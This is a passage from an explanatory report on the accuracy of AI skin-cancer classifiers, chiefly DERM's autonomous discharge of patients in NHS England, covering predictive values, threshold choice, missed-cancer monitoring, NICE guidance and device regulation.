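ADAE catches the same share of melanomas in both columns, but where melanoma is rare it raises 64 false alarms for each melanoma it finds. That figure is somewhat too high, because a clinic with so few melanomas would see more moles that are easy to recognize as benign.

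The negative predictive value rises from 98.4% to 99.9%, although ADAE is no better at recognising melanoma. Where 1% of lesions are melanomas, a program that cleared every lesion without analysing it would be right 99% of the time while missing every melanoma. A high rule-out rate therefore means little unless the company also gives the prevalence. It is more useful to compare the share of melanomas among cleared lesions with the share among all lesions. For ADAE, the share among cleared lesions is about a tenth of the overall share in both columns.

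### Choosing a threshold

Prevalence also affects where a clinic should set its threshold. Suppose a clinic considers one missed melanoma as bad as 50 unnecessary removals. Removing a lesion is then worthwhile if its chance of being melanoma, multiplied by 50, is greater than its chance of being harmless. The two sides are equal at a chance of 1 in 51, or about 2%. In general, if a missed melanoma is as bad as R unnecessary removals:

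threshold = 1 ÷ (R + 1)

This works only if a score of 0.02 really means a 2% chance of melanoma in that clinic, and calibration often fails on images from a new place. A clinic can instead count the extra errors each change of threshold would cause. The table gives these counts for the hypothetical classifier from the start of the report, first on its original 33 melanomas and 97 nevi, then in a clinic where the same 33 melanomas are mixed with 3,267 equally difficult nevi.

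| Change of threshold | Extra melanomas found | Extra nevi removed per extra melanoma, 97 nevi | Extra nevi removed per extra melanoma, 3,267 nevi |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.3 | 5 | 3.8 | 128 |
| From 0.3 to 0.1 | 2 | 13 | 438 |

If two clinics use the same classifier, with the same scores, and both accept up to 50 removals per melanoma, the one where melanoma is common should use a threshold of 0.1 and the one where it is rare should stay at 0.5. A threshold that a company fixes in advance will therefore suit some clinics much better than others.

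In PROVE-AI, biopsying only the lesions that ADAE flagged would have avoided 63 biopsies for each melanoma missed. That would be worthwhile for someone willing to do at most 50 biopsies to find one melanoma, but not for someone willing to do 100. Marchetti and colleagues weighed biopsies against missed melanomas in this way, using a measure called net benefit, and found that the dermatologists' decisions after seeing ADAE's score were at least as good as biopsying every lesion.

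### DERM in English hospitals

These calculations matter most for DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a classifier from the London company Skin Analytics, because England's National Health Service (NHS) lets it discharge patients without a dermatologist's review. General practitioners refer patients with suspicious lesions to an urgent pathway meant to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the lesion with a phone and a dermoscopic lens and checks that it is suitable for DERM.

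DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two precancerous or very early conditions, atypical nevus, or benign. It reports the most dangerous label whose threshold the lesion's score crosses, even if another label is more likely. A lesion that is probably a seborrheic keratosis still gets the label "melanoma" if its melanoma score is high enough. Patients whose lesions are all benign leave the urgent pathway, and a hospital dermatologist reviews the images of everyone else.

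Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, reported results from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The company had set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas. In April 2022, it replaced version A of the software with version B.

| | Melanomas labelled melanoma | Benign lesions cleared | Proposed discharges that a second reader overturned |
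|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Birmingham | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 49.4% | 36.0% |
| Version A, West Suffolk | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 40.7% | 48.2% |
| Version B, Birmingham | 58 of 58 (100%) | 73.4% | 39.6% |
| Version B, West Suffolk | 18 of 18 (100%) | 70.1% | 49.2% |

Version B cleared many more benign lesions without missing more melanomas, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve. But even if a classifier detects all 76 melanomas in a test, its true sensitivity could still be about 95%.

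Consultant dermatologists working with Skin Analytics acted as second readers and reviewed every patient that DERM marked for discharge. Version A marked 1,561 patients for discharge. The second readers kept 583 of them in the pathway, and 12 of those 583 had skin cancer. Version B marked 1,783 patients for discharge. The second readers overturned 734 of these decisions, and doctors found no cancers among those patients. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second reading for low-risk lesions. Three of the six authors work for Skin Analytics and the other three advise it.

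Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Commentary*, disagreed. They pointed out that DERM had assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 cases. After version B arrived, the recorded share of patients with skin cancer fell by about half in Birmingham and almost 40% in West Suffolk. A software update cannot change how many patients have cancer, so they suspected that many of the later patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. They also objected that the specificity figures left out atypical nevi, the harmless moles that are hardest to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, version B labelled only 78 of 193 atypical nevi as non-malignant.

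Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, explained that lesions were most commonly excluded because they were too large for the lens, were open or ulcerated, or lay under hair, a tattoo or a scar. Dermatologists reviewed these lesions instead, so the exclusions limit where DERM can be used but do not hide its mistakes. Thomas and colleagues also explained that they had counted patients awaiting results as not discharged, rather than as benign. But they conceded that missing results may have biased version B's accuracy and that "further missed cases of cancer may emerge". Version A's sensitivity of 95% to 97% is therefore the more reliable figure, although version A is no longer in use.

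### What a 99.8% rule-out rate means

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, has a larger set of results. It covers 33,693 lesions that newer versions of DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| DERM's label was melanoma | 776 | 5,973 |
| DERM's label was something else | 59 | 26,885 |

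The negative predictive value is 26,885 ÷ 26,944, or 99.8%. Melanomas made up 2.5% of the lesions, so labelling every lesion non-melanoma would have given 97.5%. A non-melanoma label from DERM is still informative, since only 0.2% of the lesions that received one were melanomas. The same table gives a sensitivity of 92.9%. Of the 59 melanomas that DERM labelled as something else, 19 had a label such as squamous cell carcinoma that still sent the patient to a dermatologist. The other 40, nearly one melanoma in 20, would have been sent home if nobody had checked DERM's result. They included 17 melanomas in situ and one nodular melanoma, a dangerous type.

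The white paper compared DERM's 99.8% with 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person, and proposed 99% as a safety target for such products. The target is lenient, because a product could meet it while missing almost a third of melanomas. For example, if 250 of 10,000 lesions were melanomas, a product could clear 8,000 lesions, including 80 melanomas, and 99% of the cleared lesions would still not be melanomas.

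The dermatologists' 98.9% comes from only two studies, covering 1,714 lesions. If those dermatologists also cleared about 80% of the lesions, they too missed roughly a third of the melanomas. That would be a poor result for dermatologists, so DERM's lead over them is weaker evidence than it seems. DERM's figure may also be too high because of verification bias, since the final diagnosis for many benign lesions was a dermatologist's opinion.

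The company's later monitoring data are similar. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, cites the company's figure that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers. About 6% of urgent referrals in England turn out to be skin cancer, so clearing every patient would give a negative predictive value of about 94%.

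### How hospitals look for missed cancers

These rates are only as reliable as the search for missed cancers among discharged patients. A second reader who checks every discharge gives the hospital an independent opinion on each lesion, but once DERM works alone, the hospital finds missed cancers mainly when patients come back.

Discharged patients are advised to watch the lesion and return if it changes or worries them. In NHS England's *Exploring the future*, Schofield, a dermatologist who advises the NHS, says it is essential that the hospital also text patients after six months to remind them to check the lesion again. By 2024, one hospital provider had funding to try such messages.

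Hospitals and the company also search their records for patients who return with the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed by the service if the patient returned within six months of discharge, and found none for versions A and B. That window looks too short, because NHS England's white paper identified 24 lesions that patients brought back after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient, with an average gap of 16 months. The 24 lesions included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas, though some of these may have become cancerous in the meantime.

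For each missed cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert review the images and the pathology report. They decide whether staff should have excluded the lesion, whether it looked unusual, or whether DERM made a mistake that needs correcting. For returning patients, they also judge whether the cancer was already present at the first visit.

A patient who goes to a different hospital may never enter these counts. The national cancer registry could fill this gap because it records diagnoses across England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use, lists the registry as a possible data source in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) but does not require the company to use it. Matching every discharged patient against the registry a few years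 later would be the best available test of autonomous discharge, though it would still miss undiagnosed cancers.

### The case for and against autonomous use

The main argument for letting DERM work alone is the shortage of dermatologists. In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England says that doctors referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and that 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days. Patients with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait even longer because urgent referrals take up the appointments.

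About 23% of melanoma diagnoses in 2018 came through routine referrals, according to NHS England's white paper. If DERM shortened the queues for those referrals, dermatologists might find some melanomas sooner, which could offset some of the ones DERM misses. A second reader would undo much of the saving, because the readers in Birmingham and West Suffolk kept more than a third of the proposed discharges in the pathway.

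NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) draws on two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists on skin cancers of all kinds:

| | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging images | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

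NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study was designed to show that DERM and dermatologists were equally good, and the confidence interval for the 94.0% runs from 84.7% to 98.1%. The specificity figures favour DERM over dermatologists who judge images, but DERM would keep far more harmless lesions in the urgent pathway than a dermatologist who sees the patient.

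The evidence that DERM shortens waiting times is weak. Carson, Fleming and colleagues, in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, examined public data from 24 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. After the trusts introduced an AI triage system, the share of patients waiting over 28 days fell at some trusts and rose at others, with no consistent improvement. Trusts that kept a second reader had less time to save, so the result may understate how much autonomous use could shorten waits.

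Patients who don't see a dermatologist may also miss an examination of the rest of their skin, which can reveal a melanoma that nobody had asked about. However, clinical experts told NICE that most clinics are too busy for this. DERM recognises only a limited range of harmless conditions, so a patient with an inflammatory disease may leave the urgent queue without a diagnosis and join the routine one. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred to see a doctor and worried about missed cancers.

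The evidence for people with dark skin is especially thin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on skin of the two darkest Fitzpatrick types. One was a basal cell carcinoma, one was a very early squamous cell carcinoma and none were melanomas. DERM does not assess palms, soles or nails, where melanoma in dark-skinned patients most often occurs. Those lesions go directly to a dermatologist, which is safer but means that dark-skinned patients benefit less from any time DERM saves.

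In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM, but its final guidance of May 2025 allows use for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence. A healthcare professional must still review lesions on black or brown skin, and hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy. NHS England says a new site should consider starting with second readers and can move to autonomous use once it has confidence in its local procedures. Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

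NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. It also downgraded the comparison between DERM's accuracy and that of dermatologists judging images from "essential" evidence to evidence that would only support a decision. Evidence on DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy on black or brown skin remained essential. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company must collect this evidence and hospitals need not. An independent check, such as one using the cancer registry, is more valuable because the manufacturer is responsible for the evidence.

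Stanciuc reported in October 2026 that 25 trusts already used DERM and that all 18 trusts in South East England would begin that autumn, covering another nine million people. The company expects the region to save about 27,000 appointments a year. If each saved appointment represents one discharged patient with one lesion, the company's rule-out rates imply that about 135 patients a year would be discharged with a skin cancer, including 27 with a melanoma. Dermatologists would also miss some of these cancers, but nobody knows how many.

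### Phone apps for doctors and for patients

Other classifiers run as phone apps for family doctors. Munz (2024), in *AI-Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma*, describes the Swedish trial by Papachristou and colleagues mentioned earlier. In it, 138 doctors used the Dermalyser app on 253 lesions they suspected might be melanoma. Twenty-one of the lesions were melanomas, 11 of them invasive.

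The app's sensitivity was 95.2% and its specificity 84.5%, and it flagged all the invasive melanomas. In the study sample, where 8% of lesions were melanomas, its positive predictive value was 35.9% and its negative predictive value 99.5%. If 1% of lesions were melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 6%. Papachristou and colleagues warn that using the app on all of a patient's lesions could produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification*, a critical review of the trial, concludes that the app finds more melanomas than primary care doctors but raises many more false alarms.

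Apps for the public have done much worse. In December 2026, researchers at Northwestern Medicine published a test of ten apps in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using photographs of 193 lesions, including 20 melanomas. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), no app met the study's accuracy targets for both detecting suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones, and one app missed all 20 melanomas. Lamb, a dermatologist who took no part in the study, told ABC News that such apps can give "false reassurance" or make people overly anxious.

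The study included 20 melanomas, too few to rank the better apps reliably, because each one changes an app's sensitivity by five percentage points. But an app that misses all 20 is clearly unsafe. Its users would rarely find out, because nearly all the moles they photograph are harmless.

Earlier tests were also discouraging. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 apps with an average sensitivity of 28% and an average specificity of 81% for melanoma. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, reviewed nine studies of six apps and calculated that SkinVision had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancerous and precancerous lesions. They considered the studies small and of poor quality, and in most of them clinicians, not ordinary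 users, chose the lesions and took the pictures. The 2026 results give little sign that the apps on sale have improved much since.

In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which it describes as certified for autonomous assessments from a standard smartphone. The accuracy figures for DERM come from images that trained staff took through a dermoscopic lens, so they do not show how DERM Zero performs. In the tests described earlier, CNNs trained on dermoscopic images did much worse on ordinary photographs.

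### What regulators require

Regulators sort medical devices into classes, from I for the lowest risk to III for the highest, based partly on what the maker intends the device to do. A classifier therefore faces lighter requirements if it advises a doctor than if it discharges patients alone. According to a presentation by Skin Analytics, software like DERM needs Class IIa certification in the European Union to support a doctor's decision and Class III, which usually covers devices such as pacemakers, for autonomous use. The corresponding British classes are I for supporting a doctor and IIa for autonomous use.

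For autonomous diagnosis, the NHS accepts either the British Class IIa mark (UKCA) or the European Class III mark (CE), and the UK will recognise European certificates until June 2030. DERM was a Class I device until June 2022, when it obtained the British Class IIa mark, and it now also has the European Class III mark. In 2024, Moleanalyzer Pro had a European Class IIa mark for helping doctors recognise melanoma, but not for confirming a diagnosis. SkinVision was then a Class I device sold directly to the public, with a statement that it does not diagnose skin cancer.

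In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses light scattered by the skin instead of a photograph. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* reports that DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 96% on 224 skin cancers. The FDA put the device in Class II and limited its use to helping doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over to a dermatologist.

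The FDA and Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, both require manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale and to report serious incidents. But Thomas and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither agency specified which data a company must collect, how often, or how to analyse them. A company could therefore meet its monitoring duties while following patients for too short a time to find most of the cancers its product had missed.
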